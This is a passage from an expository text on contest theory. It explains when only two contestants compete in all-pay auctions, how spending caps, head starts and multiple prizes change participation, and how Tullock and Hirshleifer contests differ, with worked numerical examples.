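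The other predictions hold up better in a near tie. In the three-way pattern, bidder 1's expected payoff is still 2 and bidder 2's is still zero. Total spending averages 7.04, compared with 7.2 when only two bidders are active. Someone could therefore use the two-bidder formula to estimate total spending without knowing whether the third bidder would take part, but not to predict how many bidders would be active.

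### What other small imperfections do

Real contests can depart from an exact tie in ways other than a gap in valuations, and economists have studied some of these in the model of sales, which has almost the same structure as the all-pay auction. In that model, several stores sell the same product. Each has captive customers, who buy there even if another store is cheaper, and all compete for shoppers, who buy wherever the price is lowest. Cutting the price is like raising a bid, because the store gives up profit on its captive customers for certain but gains the shoppers only if no rival is cheaper.

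Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1992), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, found the same continuum of equilibria when three or more identical stores compete. They argued for the symmetric equilibrium, in which every store competes for shoppers, because captive customers who could choose their store in advance would avoid any store that tended to charge more than the others. This argument does not carry over directly to the auction, which has no customers.

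Johnen and Ronayne (2019), in *The Only Dance in Town*, reached the same equilibrium in a different way, by adding a few customers who compare exactly two prices. However few these customers are, they make the symmetric equilibrium the only one. A store can no longer leave two rivals to compete for the shoppers, because for some customers it has only one rival to beat.

But if the stores instead differ slightly in how many captives they have, only the two with the fewest compete for shoppers (Ronayne 2026, *The thrango and the tiger*). Whether all the stores compete or only two therefore depends on which small change is made to a set of identical stores. Although any gap in strength restores a single equilibrium, a nearly tied contest won't necessarily have just two active contestants, because real contests have other imperfections too.

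A little luck in who wins favours the two-bidder result. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* deals with contests in which a bidder's chance of winning depends on the difference between its bid and the others'. As luck matters less and less, at least two bidders bid up to the second-highest valuation, and any others eventually drop out. This result describes a limit, and luck would presumably have to matter much less before bidder 3 dropped out if the second- and third-highest valuations were 8 and 7.9 than if they were 8 and 6.

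A contest with a single equilibrium can also have more than two active contestants. In the supplement to *Asymmetric Models of Sales*, Myatt and Ronayne (2025) let stores differ in their unit costs as well as in their numbers of captive customers. They found a single equilibrium for all but exceptional values of these quantities, yet three or more stores may compete for shoppers in it. One store is willing to cut prices across the whole range, but it faces different opponents in different parts of the range. This cannot happen in the all-pay auction with distinct valuations, because a bidder with a lower valuation is weaker at every level of effort.

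## Unequal costs, several prizes and spending caps

In the all-pay auction, each bidder pays a constant amount per unit of effort, so a bidder with a lower valuation is weaker at every level of effort. In other contests, one contestant may have the advantage at low levels of effort and another at high levels. For example, one firm may copy an existing product cheaply but find every improvement expensive, while a rival spends heavily on a laboratory before it has a product but can then improve it cheaply. The imitator is stronger at low quality and its rival at high quality, so the two firms can't be ranked by a single number.

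In Siegel's all-pay contests, each contestant chooses a score, such as the quality of a prototype or the degree of influence over an official, and the cost of reaching a given score can differ between contestants. The contestants with the m highest scores each win one of m identical prizes.

### Reach, threshold and power

Siegel ranks contestants by reach, the highest score each could choose without loss if it were sure to win. With m prizes, the threshold is the reach of contestant m + 1, so with one prize it is the second-highest reach. A contestant's power is its payoff from winning with a score at the threshold. With one prize and valuations of 10, 8 and 6, the powers are 2, 0 and −2, as calculated earlier.

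The payoff theorem states that in every equilibrium each contestant's expected payoff equals its power, or zero if its power is negative. The theorem requires that contestant m + 1 be the only one with a power of exactly zero, and that its costs still be rising as it approaches the threshold.

Each of the top m contestants can guarantee a payoff equal to its power by scoring just above the threshold, because no contestant outside the top m would score that high. It can't earn more, because it must sometimes score up to the threshold. Otherwise contestant m + 1 could score lower, win a prize for certain and make a profit. The remaining contestants earn nothing because in any group of m + 1 contestants, at least one sometimes chooses a score that almost never wins. All the scores it chooses must earn it the same, so it expects zero. If the group is the top m plus one other, that contestant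 must be the other one, because the top m all expect a profit.

So the number of contestants who expect a profit equals the number of prizes. More can take part, because a contestant who expects zero profit may still be active, as bidder 2 is in the all-pay auction. Siegel's participation theorem limits how many are active, using normalised costs (the cost of a score divided by the value of the prize). If contestant m + 1 has a strictly lower normalised cost than every weaker contestant, at every score that has a positive cost for the weaker one, then at most m + 1 contestants are active. The proof is much like the one for bidder 3, with contestant m + 1 in place of bidder 2.

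Unit costs therefore don't have to be constant. Suppose three bidders value a prize at 10, 8 and 6, and a score of x costs each of them x². Relabelling every score with its cost turns this into the ordinary auction, so bidder 3 stays out. The two-bidder result requires only that bidder 2 has the advantage over bidder 3 at every score.

### A firm with cheap low scores

Siegel shows what can happen without that advantage, using an example in which three firms lobby for a monopoly worth 100 to each of them. Firm 1 pays 0.8 per point of influence and firm 2 pays 1. Firm 3 has a good reputation but poor lobbyists, so it pays 0.2 per point for the first 50 points and 3.8 per point after that. A score of 50 costs the three firms 40, 50 and 10, and a score of 100 costs them 80, 100 and 200. Their reaches are 125, 100 and about 74.

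If firm 3 stayed out, firms 1 and 2 would compete as in the two-bidder result. A score of 50 would then beat firm 1 half the time and firm 2 60% of the time, so it would beat both 30% of the time. Firm 3 could achieve that score at a cost of 10 and win 30 on average, so it cannot stay out in equilibrium. Firms 1 and 2 are also active in every equilibrium, so three firms compete for one prize.

Firm 3 still expects to earn nothing, because its power is −100. The other firms change their bidding until its profit disappears. One equilibrium looks like this:

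| Firm | Positive scores it uses | How often it scores zero | Average spending | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 100 | never | 48 | 68% | 20 |
| 2 | 57 to 100 | 66% | 27 | 27% | 0 |
| 3 | up to 57 | 30% | 5 | 5% | 0 |

Firm 1 competes with firm 3 at the lower scores and with firm 2 at the higher ones, much as one store did in the model of sales. Without firm 3, firms 1 and 2 would spend 40 each and win 60% and 40% of the time. Total spending is 80 with or without firm 3. Siegel points out that adding firm 3 changes what each firm spends but not the total, because the prize is worth the same to all three and their expected payoffs don't change.

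With one prize, at most one firm can thus expect a profit, but any number may break even. Only the strict ordering of costs reduces the number of active contestants to two.

Without that ordering, even the third firm to compete may differ between equilibria. Siegel adds a fourth firm whose costs are lower than firm 3's at low scores and the same at higher scores. For some such costs, firm 3 competes and firm 4 stays out in one equilibrium, while the reverse happens in another. Firm 4 can stay out despite its lower costs because it would have to beat three active rivals, while firm 3 has to beat only two.

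An exact tie at the top also matters more when costs cross. Suppose firms 1 and 2 both have a reach of 100 and a power of zero, and firm 3 can score 90 at almost no cost but can hardly score any higher. In one equilibrium that Siegel constructs, firms 1 and 2 each score zero about 90% of the time, and firm 3 expects to earn about 81% of the prize's value. A slight change in firm 1's or firm 2's valuation breaks the tie and eliminates this equilibrium, and firm 3's expected payoff returns to zero.

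*Participation in deterministic contests* (Siegel, 2012) showed that private information about contestants' strength is neither necessary nor sufficient for more than m + 1 of them to take part. Economists had usually associated extra participants with such private information. *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry* (Riyanto, Yang and Zhu, 2025) tested contests with crossing costs in the laboratory. Bids and payoffs largely followed the theory, but the weakest contestants took part more often than predicted because low bids cost them little.

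### Head starts

A contestant has a head start if it begins with a positive score before spending anything, like an incumbent politician whose name voters already know. A large enough head start can leave no contestants active.

Suppose two firms each value a prize at 10 and pay 1 per point, but firm 1 starts with 4 points. Firm 2 must spend at least 4 to have any chance of winning. The equilibrium follows from an example in Siegel (2008), *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*. Each firm spends nothing 40% of the time and otherwise chooses a score between 4 and 10, with every score equally likely. On average, firm 1 spends 1.8 and wins 58% of the time, while firm 2 spends 4.2 and wins 42%.

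Here the favoured firm spends less than its rival, whereas a bidder whose advantage is a higher valuation spends more than its rival. Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, found the same reversal for any number of prizes when contestants value them equally and differ only in their head starts.

If firm 1 starts with 10 points or more, neither firm spends anything. Firm 2 would have to pay at least the full value of the prize to catch up, so firm 1 wins without adding to its score. A higher valuation never has this effect, however large the gap, because a bidder certain that its rival would stay out would cut its bid, which would give the rival a reason to bid. A firm with a large enough head start would save nothing by lowering its score, so its rival still has no reason to bid.

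Head starts alone do not lead a third contestant to compete. If three firms value the prize at 10 and start with 4, 2 and 0 points, every score above zero costs the third firm more than the second, so at most two firms compete. In the lobbying example, firm 3 had to compete because it had both an advantage at low scores and very high costs at higher ones.

Two contestants may also decline to compete when entering is expensive and someone will get the prize anyway. Shelegia and Wilson (2022), in *Costly Participation and Default Allocations in All-Pay Contests*, study cases such as a contract that an incumbent keeps unless a rival bids for it, and find that both, one or neither of two players may compete. For example, suppose a prize is worth 10 to each of two firms, entering costs 6, and a coin toss awards the prize if neither enters. A firm that entered alone would win but keep only 4, less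 than the 5 it expects from the coin toss, so both can stay out in equilibrium.

### More than one prize

With two identical prizes and ordered costs, three bidders are active. Suppose four bidders value a prize at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and nobody can win more than one. The threshold is now bidder 3's reach, 6, so the powers are 4, 2, 0 and −2 and the expected payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and 0. Siegel's formulas for the strategies give the rest of the table:

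| Bidder | Positive bids it uses | How often it bids zero | Average bid | Chance of a prize | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 6 | never | 4.40 | 84% | 4 |
| 2 | up to 6 | never | 3.64 | 70.5% | 2 |
| 3 | up to 6 | 25% | 2.73 | 45.5% | 0 |
| 4 | none | always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidder 3 has to be active because bidders 1 and 2 would otherwise each win a prize for almost nothing, and bidder 3 could then outbid one of them cheaply. Bidder 4 stays out for the same reason that bidder 3 stays out when there is one prize. Bidder 3 wins half the time with a bid of 3, so its expected winnings just cover the bid. Bidder 4 would win no more often with the same bid, and since it values a prize at 4, its expected winnings would be at most 2.

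With a single prize, the same four bidders would have expected profits of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and only the first two would be active. With a second prize, bidder 2 also expects a profit, bidder 3 breaks even on average, and average total spending rises from 7.2 to 10.77. The number of active bidders is one more than the number of prizes, so two compete when there is one prize. The extra bidder expects no profit but keeps the others bidding.

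Derek Clark and Christian Riis derived this kind of equilibrium in 1998 and claimed it was the only one. Siegel found a mistake in their proof of uniqueness and supplied a correct proof. The equilibrium is unique even if some bidders have equal valuations, provided nobody ties with bidder m + 1. With two prizes, valuations of 10, 10, 6 and 4 satisfy this condition, but valuations of 10, 8, 6 and 6 do not.

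The rule can fail when one prize is bigger than the other. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions with Two Heterogeneous Prizes* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two strong bidders, who value the first prize at 10 and the second at 5, and a weak bidder, who values them at 4 and 2. In one equilibrium, only the strong bidders are active, although there are two prizes.

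If the weak bidder stays out, each strong bidder is sure of at least the second prize, so the two compete only for the extra 5 that the first prize is worth. They spread their bids evenly between 0 and 5, and each expects a payoff of 5. If the weak bidder bid 2.5, it would win the first prize a quarter of the time and the second prize half the time. Its average winnings would be 1 + 1 = 2, less than the bid, so the strong bidders' competition for the first prize also deters it from competing for the second. If the two prizes were equally valuable, the strong bidders would have no reason to bid against each other, and the weak bidder would have to be active.

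A valuable second prize can instead favour the bidder that seems weaker. Cohen and colleagues find cases in which the bidder with the lowest value for the first prize is the only one to expect a profit, because it values the second prize highly and its rivals do not. It can bid hard for the first prize because it may still win the second if it loses. Identifying the strongest bidders then requires knowing how much they value both prizes.

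More regular cases are easier to solve. In *Asymmetric all-pay contests with heterogeneous prizes*, Xiao (2016) proved that the equilibrium is unique when contestants have ordered marginal costs and the prizes follow a geometric or quadratic sequence. In *Equilibrium analysis of the all-pay contest with two nonidentical prizes*, Xiao (2018) showed that the equilibrium is also unique, except in exceptional cases, when there are two unequal prizes and unit costs are constant.

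### Caps on spending

So far, any bidder could outbid a rival if it was willing to pay enough. Election law often prevents this, and a limited budget may too. Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* analyzes auctions in which no bid may exceed a fixed cap.

For bidders who value the prize at 10, 8 and 6, some examples are:

| Cap | Active bidders | Expected payoffs | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
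| none | 1 and 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 7.2 |
| 3.9 | 1 and 2 | 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 7.8 |
| 2.5 | 1 and 2 | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.83, 1.17, 0.5 | 4.5 |

With a cap of 6, bidders 1 and 2 still choose their bids at random, but each sometimes bids exactly 6. If the cap is below 4, which is half of bidder 2's valuation, both always bid the cap and the winner is chosen by coin toss. A cap of 3.9 raises total spending because bidder 1 can no longer deter bidder 2 with high bids. Che and Gale warn that limits on political contributions could therefore increase the total contributed, and they suggest that limits on research spending might have the same effect.

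With a cap of 1.5, all three bidders bid the cap and each has a one-in-three chance of winning. That chance is worth 2 to bidder 3, so its expected profit after paying its bid is 0.5. Any lower bid would lose and earn at most zero. The proof of the two-bidder result rules out such ties because any bidder could break them by bidding slightly more, but the cap prevents this.

More generally, the k strongest bidders can all bid the cap in equilibrium if the cap is below vk/k and above the next bidder's valuation divided by k + 1. The weakest of the k then profits from a 1/k chance of winning, while the next bidder would expect a loss from joining them. Any number of bidders can take part if the cap is low enough. For example, with a cap of 0.5, eleven bidders who each value the prize at 6 can all bid the cap and expect a small profit.

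A cap can also let bidder 3 take bidder 2's place, which is impossible in the ordinary auction. Suppose the cap is 2.8 and bidders 1 and 3 both bid it. Bidder 3 wins half the time and earns 0.2 on average. Bidder 2 is stronger than bidder 3 but cannot bid above the cap. If it matched their bids, its one-in-three chance of winning would be worth only 2.67, less than its bid, so it stays out. In another equilibrium, bidders 1 and 2 bid the cap and bidder 3 stays out. Che and Gale note that the identity of the active bidders may not be unique.

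Siegel's payoff theorem fails here because all three bidders have the same reach, the cap, and all may expect a profit from a single prize. *All-Pay Contests with Constraints* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) extends the theorem to contests in which the relevant reaches remain distinct under the caps. They can be distinct even under a common spending limit if one contestant has a head start. In the earlier example with a prize of 10 and a head start of 4, a spending limit of 6 cuts the challenger's reach from 10 to 6 and raises the incumbent's expected payoff from 4 to 8. With a limit below 4, the challenger cannot catch up, so nobody spends anything.

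A spending limit may also change which contestants are the strongest. Pastine and Pastine consider an election with an incumbent, a challenger and a charismatic third candidate. Suppose office is worth 10 to each. The incumbent starts with 2 points and raises money at half the others' cost, while each unit the third candidate spends adds 1.5 points to its score, against 1 for the others. With no limit, the incumbent has the highest reach and expects to earn 3.5. A limit of 6 gives the third candidate a reach of 9, against 8 for the incumbent and 6 for the challenger, so only the third candidate expects a profit. If the limit is 3, the incumbent's head start gives it the highest reach again, and its expected payoff rises to 8.75.

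*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) found in an experiment that caps significantly reduced weaker bidders' tendency to give up, as did tie-breaking rules that favoured them.

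## When spending does not settle who wins

In the all-pay auction, the highest bid always wins. In research and lobbying, spending the most rarely guarantees success. A small laboratory sometimes makes the discovery a larger one was looking for, and an official may side with the lobbyist who spent less. If the highest bidder can lose, a weak bidder has some chance against rivals who outspend it, so bidder 3 may no longer have a reason to stay out.

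A contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's spending into probabilities of winning. Tullock proposed the best-known alternative to the all-pay rule in 1980. In a Tullock contest, a bidder who spends xi wins with probability

xi^r / (x1^r + x2^r + … + xn^r),

and every bidder still pays what it spends. The exponent r sets the contest's decisiveness, meaning how surely the biggest spender wins. If two bidders spend 6 and 4, the first wins 55% of the time when r is 0.5, 60% when r is 1, 69% when r is 2 and 88% when r is 5. When r is 20, it wins almost every time. As r grows without limit, the contest turns into the all-pay auction.

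### Spending as lottery tickets

When r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of spending buys one ticket. Suppose three bidders value the prize at 10, 8 and 6, and bidder 3 stays out. The other two then spend 4.44 in total. If bidder 3 bids 0.1, it has about a 1 in 45 chance of winning. It needs only a 1 in 60 chance to break even, so the bid is profitable here, though it would lose money in the all-pay auction.

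The general rule follows from what one more unit of spending is worth. Let X be total spending. Bidder i holds a share xi/X of the tickets, so its expected payoff is vi·xi/X − xi. Extra spending adds to its own tickets but also to the total, and the bidder should stop where the gain from a little more spending equals its cost:

vi·(X − xi)/X² = 1.

Rearranging gives bidder i's chance of winning:

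xi/X = 1 − X/vi.

A bidder spends in equilibrium only if its valuation, vi, is greater than total spending, X. For a bidder who has spent nothing, a very small purchase adds vi/X to expected winnings per unit, at a cost of 1 per unit. If vi is no greater than X, the purchase doesn't pay and the bidder stays out. Total spending is therefore the participation threshold.

If k bidders are active, their chances must add up to 1. Adding up the k equations and solving for X gives

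X = (k − 1)/(1/v1 + 1/v2 + … + 1/vk).

We can find k by starting with the two strongest bidders and calculating their total spending. If the next bidder's valuation is higher than that total, that bidder joins and the total rises. We continue down the list until a bidder's valuation is no higher than the total. After each bidder joins, the new total is still below that bidder's valuation, so nobody admitted earlier wants to leave.

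If bidders value the prize at 10, 8 and 6, the first two would spend a total of 80/18, or 4.44, if they competed alone. Bidder 3's valuation of 6 is higher than that total, so all three bidders compete and total spending is 5.11.

| Bidder | Spending if bidder 3 cannot enter | Spending with all three | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 49% | 2.39 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.85 | 36% | 1.05 |
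| 3 | 0 | 0.76 | 15% | 0.13 |

A fourth bidder who valued the prize at 5 would stay out, but one who valued it at 5.5 would join.

Each bidder in the lottery makes a fixed bid, whereas bidders in the all-pay auction randomize. An extra penny buys only a fraction of one per cent of the tickets, so a bidder loses almost nothing if its rivals can predict its bid. All three bidders also expect a profit, even though there is only one prize.

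### When bidder 3 joins

With three bidders, bidder 3 joins only if v3 exceeds v1v2/(v1 + v2). This threshold always lies between half of v2 and v2, so bidder 3 joins whenever its valuation equals bidder 2's and stays out whenever its valuation is half of bidder 2's or less. Between those limits, whether it joins depends on bidder 1's valuation.

Suppose bidder 1's valuation rises from 10 to 40 while the others stay at 8 and 6. The two strongest bidders would spend a total of 320/48, or 6.67, which is more than the prize is worth to bidder 3. Only they take part, as in the two-bidder result, and bidder 1 wins five times in six. At these values of v2 and v3, bidder 3 drops out once v1 reaches 24. In the all-pay auction, bidder 1's valuation does not affect whether bidder 3 takes part.

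Near ties matter much less in a Tullock contest with r = 1 than in an all-pay auction. With valuations of 10, 8 and 8, bidder 3 wins the Tullock contest 28.6% of the time. If its valuation falls to 7.9, it wins 28.0% of the time, while in the all-pay auction the same change eliminates every equilibrium in which it bids. An observer who knows the valuations only roughly can therefore predict fairly well who will bid in the Tullock contest, unless a bidder is close to the threshold for participating.

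Hillman and Riley (1989) studied this kind of contest alongside the all-pay auction and found that low valuations can deter entry here too. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved contests with any number of contestants who may differ in how much they value the prize or how effectively they compete for it. Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proved that the equilibrium in fixed bids is unique and examined the effect of a contestant arriving or leaving. An extra contestant raises the share of the prize's value that the contest uses up and lowers the others' chances of winning, though each of them may spend more or less.

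In the table, bidder 1 spends slightly more and bidder 2 spends less when bidder 3 enters. A bidder who already holds most of the tickets responds to new competition by buying more to defend its share. A bidder with a minority of the tickets buys fewer, because each additional ticket is worth less to it as the total grows.

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, gave a simpler proof of uniqueness that solves for one unknown, total spending X, instead of each bidder's spending. For each possible X, they find the share bidder i would want to contribute. With r = 1, this share is 1 − X/vi, or zero if X is greater than vi. Each bidder's share falls as X rises until it reaches zero, so the shares can add up to 1 at only one value of X.

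Strong bidders can also crowd out weaker ones without limiting the contest to two. Five bidders who each value the prize at 10 spend 8 in total, so nobody who values it at 8 or less joins them. With only four, the total is 7.5, and a bidder who values the prize at 8 can still profit. Cornes and Hartley proved more generally that enough contestants of the strongest type drive out everyone else. All the strongest contestants remain active, however many there are.

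A small entry cost could still keep bidder 3 out of the contest. Its expected profit is only 0.13, about 2% of its value for the prize, so it would stay out if there were a fixed entry cost of 0.2 and the other two were in. In *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, Cornes and Hartley (2002) let contestants decide one after another whether to pay such a fee before the contest begins. They focus mainly on waste, which includes the fees themselves, even when a high fee reduces spending in the contest by keeping the number of contestants down.

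### More luck, and a little less

If r is below 1, nobody drops out, because the first tiny amount of spending has a very large effect relative to its cost. With r = 0.5, for example, spending 0.0001 gives a bidder a hundredth as much weight in the draw as spending 1, at a ten-thousandth of the cost. At this r, bidders who value the prize at 10, 8 and 6 win 39%, 34% and 28% of the time, and a fourth who valued it at 0.1 would also spend a little.

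Cornes and Hartley find this implausible and suggest replacing x^r with (x + k)^r − k^r, where k is a small positive number. Returns still diminish, but the effect of the first unit of spending is now finite. Each contestant then has a dropout point again, a level of total spending above which they spend nothing. The prediction that everyone takes part therefore depends on the formula's shape near zero, and it need not hold even when luck plays a large role in the contest.

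When r is greater than 1, small bids are weak in proportion to their cost, and bidders need to spend a substantial amount or nothing. Suppose a bidder settles on a positive bid that gives it a chance p of winning. For a little more spending to bring neither gain nor loss, the bid must equal r·v·p(1 − p). The bidder's expected payoff is then

v·p·[1 − r(1 − p)],

which is negative unless p is at least (r − 1)/r. With r = 1.5, no bidder will settle for less than a one-in-three chance, so at most three can take part. With r = 1.25, the minimum chance is one in five, and at most five can. In general, an equilibrium in fixed bids has at most r/(r − 1) active bidders, a limit that Cornes and Hartley derived for contestants of unequal strength.

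Unequal valuations can reduce the number of active bidders far below this limit. With valuations of 10, 8 and 6, bidder 3 drops out when r reaches about 1.09, although the formula would allow as many as twelve active bidders. As r rises from 1 to that point, bidder 3's chance of winning falls from 15% to about 8%. It then drops to zero, because with any smaller chance bidder 3's expected winnings would not cover its spending. Raising r from 1 to 1.09 otherwise changes little, since a bidder who supplies 60% of the spending in a two-way contest wins 61% of the time instead of 60%.

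| Decisiveness | Chances of winning | Expected payoffs | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 39%, 34%, 28% | 2.69, 1.80, 1.05 | 2.68 |
| r = 1 | 49%, 36%, 15% | 2.39, 1.05, 0.13 | 5.11 |
| r = 1.5 | 58%, 42%, 0 | 2.18, 0.42, 0 | 6.56 |
| r = 2 | 60%, 40%, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 7.20 |
| All-pay auction | 60%, 40%, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 7.20 |

Total spending rises down the table even as the number of active bidders falls. Three active bidders can therefore compete much less intensely than two.

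The second-strongest bidder loses the most when spending has more influence on who wins. Its expected payoff falls from 1.80 to zero, while bidder 1's falls to about three quarters of its level at r = 0.5.

### When a weaker bidder takes a stronger one's place

When r is between 1 and 2, the active bidders aren't always the strongest. Cornes and Hartley found that a contest can have several equilibria, including some in which a contestant stays out while less efficient ones compete.

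Suppose r is 1.5 and four bidders value the prize at 10, 8, 8 and 8. In one equilibrium, bidder 1, the strongest, stays out, while the other three each spend 2.67, win a third of the time and break even. If bidder 1 bid 3, it would win only 28% of the time and lose 0.15 on average, and no other positive bid would do noticeably better. In another equilibrium, bidder 1 competes against one of the others, and the remaining two stay out.

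Bidder 1 could never be shut out like this in the all-pay auction, because it could bid just over 8 and win for certain. In the Tullock contest, it could outspend everyone else and still have a large chance of losing. Bidder 1 stays out only if the gap in valuations is fairly small. If it valued the prize at 11, it would profit from joining the other three.

There may also be no equilibrium in fixed bids. With valuations of 10, 8 and 6, none exists when r is between about 1.69 and 2. If bidder 2 always bid, it could no longer cover its costs, but if it always stayed out, bidder 1 would cut its own bid to almost nothing. In equilibrium, bidder 1 still makes a fixed bid, while bidder 2 randomizes between zero and one positive bid. Bidder 3 stays out because it values the prize less than bidder 2, who at best breaks even, so any positive bid would lose it money.

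Economists know little about this range beyond small examples. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) notes that there are very few theoretical results, even on whether an equilibrium exists, when unequal players face increasing returns. The paper finds that a computer can search efficiently for fixed-bid equilibria as long as only a few contestants have an r between 1 and 2. A modeller who chooses an r in this range can therefore calculate who takes part in a particular small contest, but has no general rule like the one for r = 1.

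### From r = 2 to the all-pay auction

At r = 2, the numbers in the table match those of the all-pay auction exactly, although luck still matters a great deal. Bidder 1 always bids 4, Bidder 2 bids 4 with probability 0.8 and zero otherwise, and Bidder 3 stays out.

If bidder 1 bids 4, bidder 2's expected payoff from a bid of x is 8x²/(x² + 16) − x. This equals −x(x − 4)²/(x² + 16), which is zero if x is 0 or 4 and negative for every other positive bid. Bidder 2 is therefore willing to alternate between 0 and 4. Bidder 1 wins outright when bidder 2 bids zero, which adds 2 to bidder 1's expected payoff. The rest of bidder 1's expected payoff has the same form as bidder 2's, so its best bid is 4, which gives it an expected payoff of 2.

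Bidder 3 values the prize at only 6, and any bid would give it at most the same chance of winning as bidder 2 would have with that bid. So it would lose, on average, at least a quarter of whatever it bids. The same limit holds in the all-pay auction, for the same reason.

The construction extends to higher values of r. If two bidders both value the prize at v2 and r is above 2, they have no equilibrium in fixed bids, but Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that they have one in which both randomise in the same way. Each then expects a payoff of zero. If bidder 1's valuation rises to v1, bidder 1 keeps the same strategy, and bidder 2 bids zero with probability 1 − v2/v1 and otherwise bids as before. Neither has a reason to change, and bidder 3 still stays out.

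Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, established that an equilibrium with the payoffs of the all-pay auction exists for a broad class of contest success functions. Roughly, the rule must treat all contestants alike, and a contestant's chance of winning must respond strongly enough to its own spending. An earlier version, *All-Pay Auction Equilibria in Contests* (2007), covers any number of contestants with any valuations. Kirkegaard (2010) points out in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* that such an equilibrium exists in Tullock contests whenever r is at least 2.

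The two-bidder result can therefore hold even when the biggest spender sometimes loses. At r = 2, a bidder who spends twice as much as its only rival loses one time in five, but the contest still has an equilibrium with the same active bidders, payoffs and average spending as an all-pay auction.

Alcalde and Dahm described their finding as a "partial robustness result", since showing that one such equilibrium exists does not rule out others. Ewerhart (2017) addressed this gap in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* with a measure of how close a contest is to the all-pay auction. Under simple conditions on that measure, every equilibrium has the same expected payoff for each bidder and the same average total spending as the all-pay auction. Ewerhart's *Elastic contests and the robustness of the all-pay auctions* traced the result to how contestants react to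 a rival's bid. In contests the paper calls elastic, a contestant either outbids a standing bid or doesn't bid at all, and in any equilibrium at most one contestant expects a profit.

### Whether matching payoffs fix who is active

An active bidder and an inactive one can both expect a payoff of zero, so payoffs alone do not determine who takes part. Knowing total spending as well is not enough. With valuations of 10, 8 and 6, payoffs of 2, 0 and 0 and total spending of 7.2 are consistent with bidder 3 staying out, but also with winning chances of 65%, 30% and 5%. In the second case, bidder 3 would spend 0.3 on average, which equals its expected winnings.

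If r is high enough, though, the proof from the all-pay auction can be adapted to exclude bidder 3. For example, let r be 20, with the same payoffs as in the all-pay auction, and let bidder 3's highest bid be 5. That bid must win at least five times in six to break even. Bidder 2 could bid 6, at least 20% more than bidder 3 ever bids. Since 1.2 to the power of 20 is about 38, bidder 3's weight in the draw would be at most one thirty-eighth of bidder 2's. Bidder 2 would also do better against bidder 1 with 6 than bidder 3 does with 5. Bidder 2's chance of winning would therefore be at least 97% of bidder 3's, or about 0.81. The prize is worth 8 to bidder 2, so its expected winnings would be about 6.5, more than its bid of 6. But bidder 2 cannot expect a profit if payoffs match those of the all-pay auction, so bidder 3 cannot be active.

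The same calculation works for any highest bid. When bidders 2 and 3 have valuations of 8 and 6, it shows that bidder 3 stays out whenever r is 12 or more. When their valuations are 8 and 7.9, bidder 2 has much less to gain from outbidding bidder 3, and the calculation rules out bidder 3 only once r is nearly 600. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so bidder 3 may drop out at much lower values of r. When the three valuations are 10, 8 and 6 and r is between 2 and 12, an equilibrium with two active bidders exists, but the argument does not establish whether there is also one with three.

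Contests that begin with only two bidders are better understood. Ewerhart (2024) proved in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* that the two-player Tullock contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies. Levine and Mattozzi (2022) found in *Success in contests* that under many smooth success functions, two contestants choose among only a finite number of bids. As luck disappears, these bids fill in the range and approach the even spread of the all-pay auction.

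### Noise that depends on the lead

The Tullock rule depends on the ratio of bids. Bids of 2 and 1 give the same odds as bids of 200 and 100. Jack Hirshleifer proposed a different rule in the late 1980s, mainly for military conflict, in which the odds depend on the difference. In a Hirshleifer contest, a bidder who spends xi wins with probability

e^(αxi) / (e^(αx1) + e^(αx2) + … + e^(αxn)).

Here α measures decisiveness, as r does in the Tullock contest, and an infinitely large α again gives the all-pay auction. With two bidders and α = 0.5, a bidder who bids 2 more than the other wins 73% of the time, whether the bids are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

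In a Hirshleifer contest, a bidder who spends nothing can still win, whereas in a Tullock contest that bidder is certain to lose if anyone else spends anything. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) points out that Hirshleifer proposed his rule partly for this reason, since defenders who commit few resources often survive a war.

When spending does not settle who wins, even the strongest two bidders may spend nothing. Spending raises a bidder's chance of winning, p, at a rate of αp(1 − p) per unit, which is never more than α/4. A bidder therefore spends nothing if its valuation is 4/α or less, whatever the others do. If α = 0.4, this threshold is 10, so bidders with valuations of 10, 8 and 6 all spend nothing and each wins a third of the time.

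With α = 0.5, the figure falls to 8, and only bidder 1 becomes active. It spends 3.31 and wins 72% of the time. The other two spend nothing and each win 14% of the time, so the expected payoff is 1.11 for bidder 2 and 0.83 for bidder 3. Both do better than in the all-pay auction.

At most one bidder can make a fixed positive bid in equilibrium. While a bidder's chance of winning is below one half, each extra unit of spending raises that chance by more than the previous unit did. If the last unit was worth spending, the next is worth even more, so the bidder would keep spending until its chance passed one half. Only one bidder can have a chance above one half. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* confirms that at high and intermediate levels of noise, players make fixed bids in equilibrium and at most one bids more than zero.

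For two contestants, Ewerhart (2021) proved in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that the equilibrium is always unique and is one of four types. In "peace", neither side commits resources, and in "submission", only the stronger side does. In "insurgency", the stronger side commits a fixed amount while the weaker one alternates between nothing and an occasional large attack, much like bidder 2 in the Tullock contest with r = 2. In "war", both sides randomise. In all four types, the weaker side sometimes or always commits nothing.

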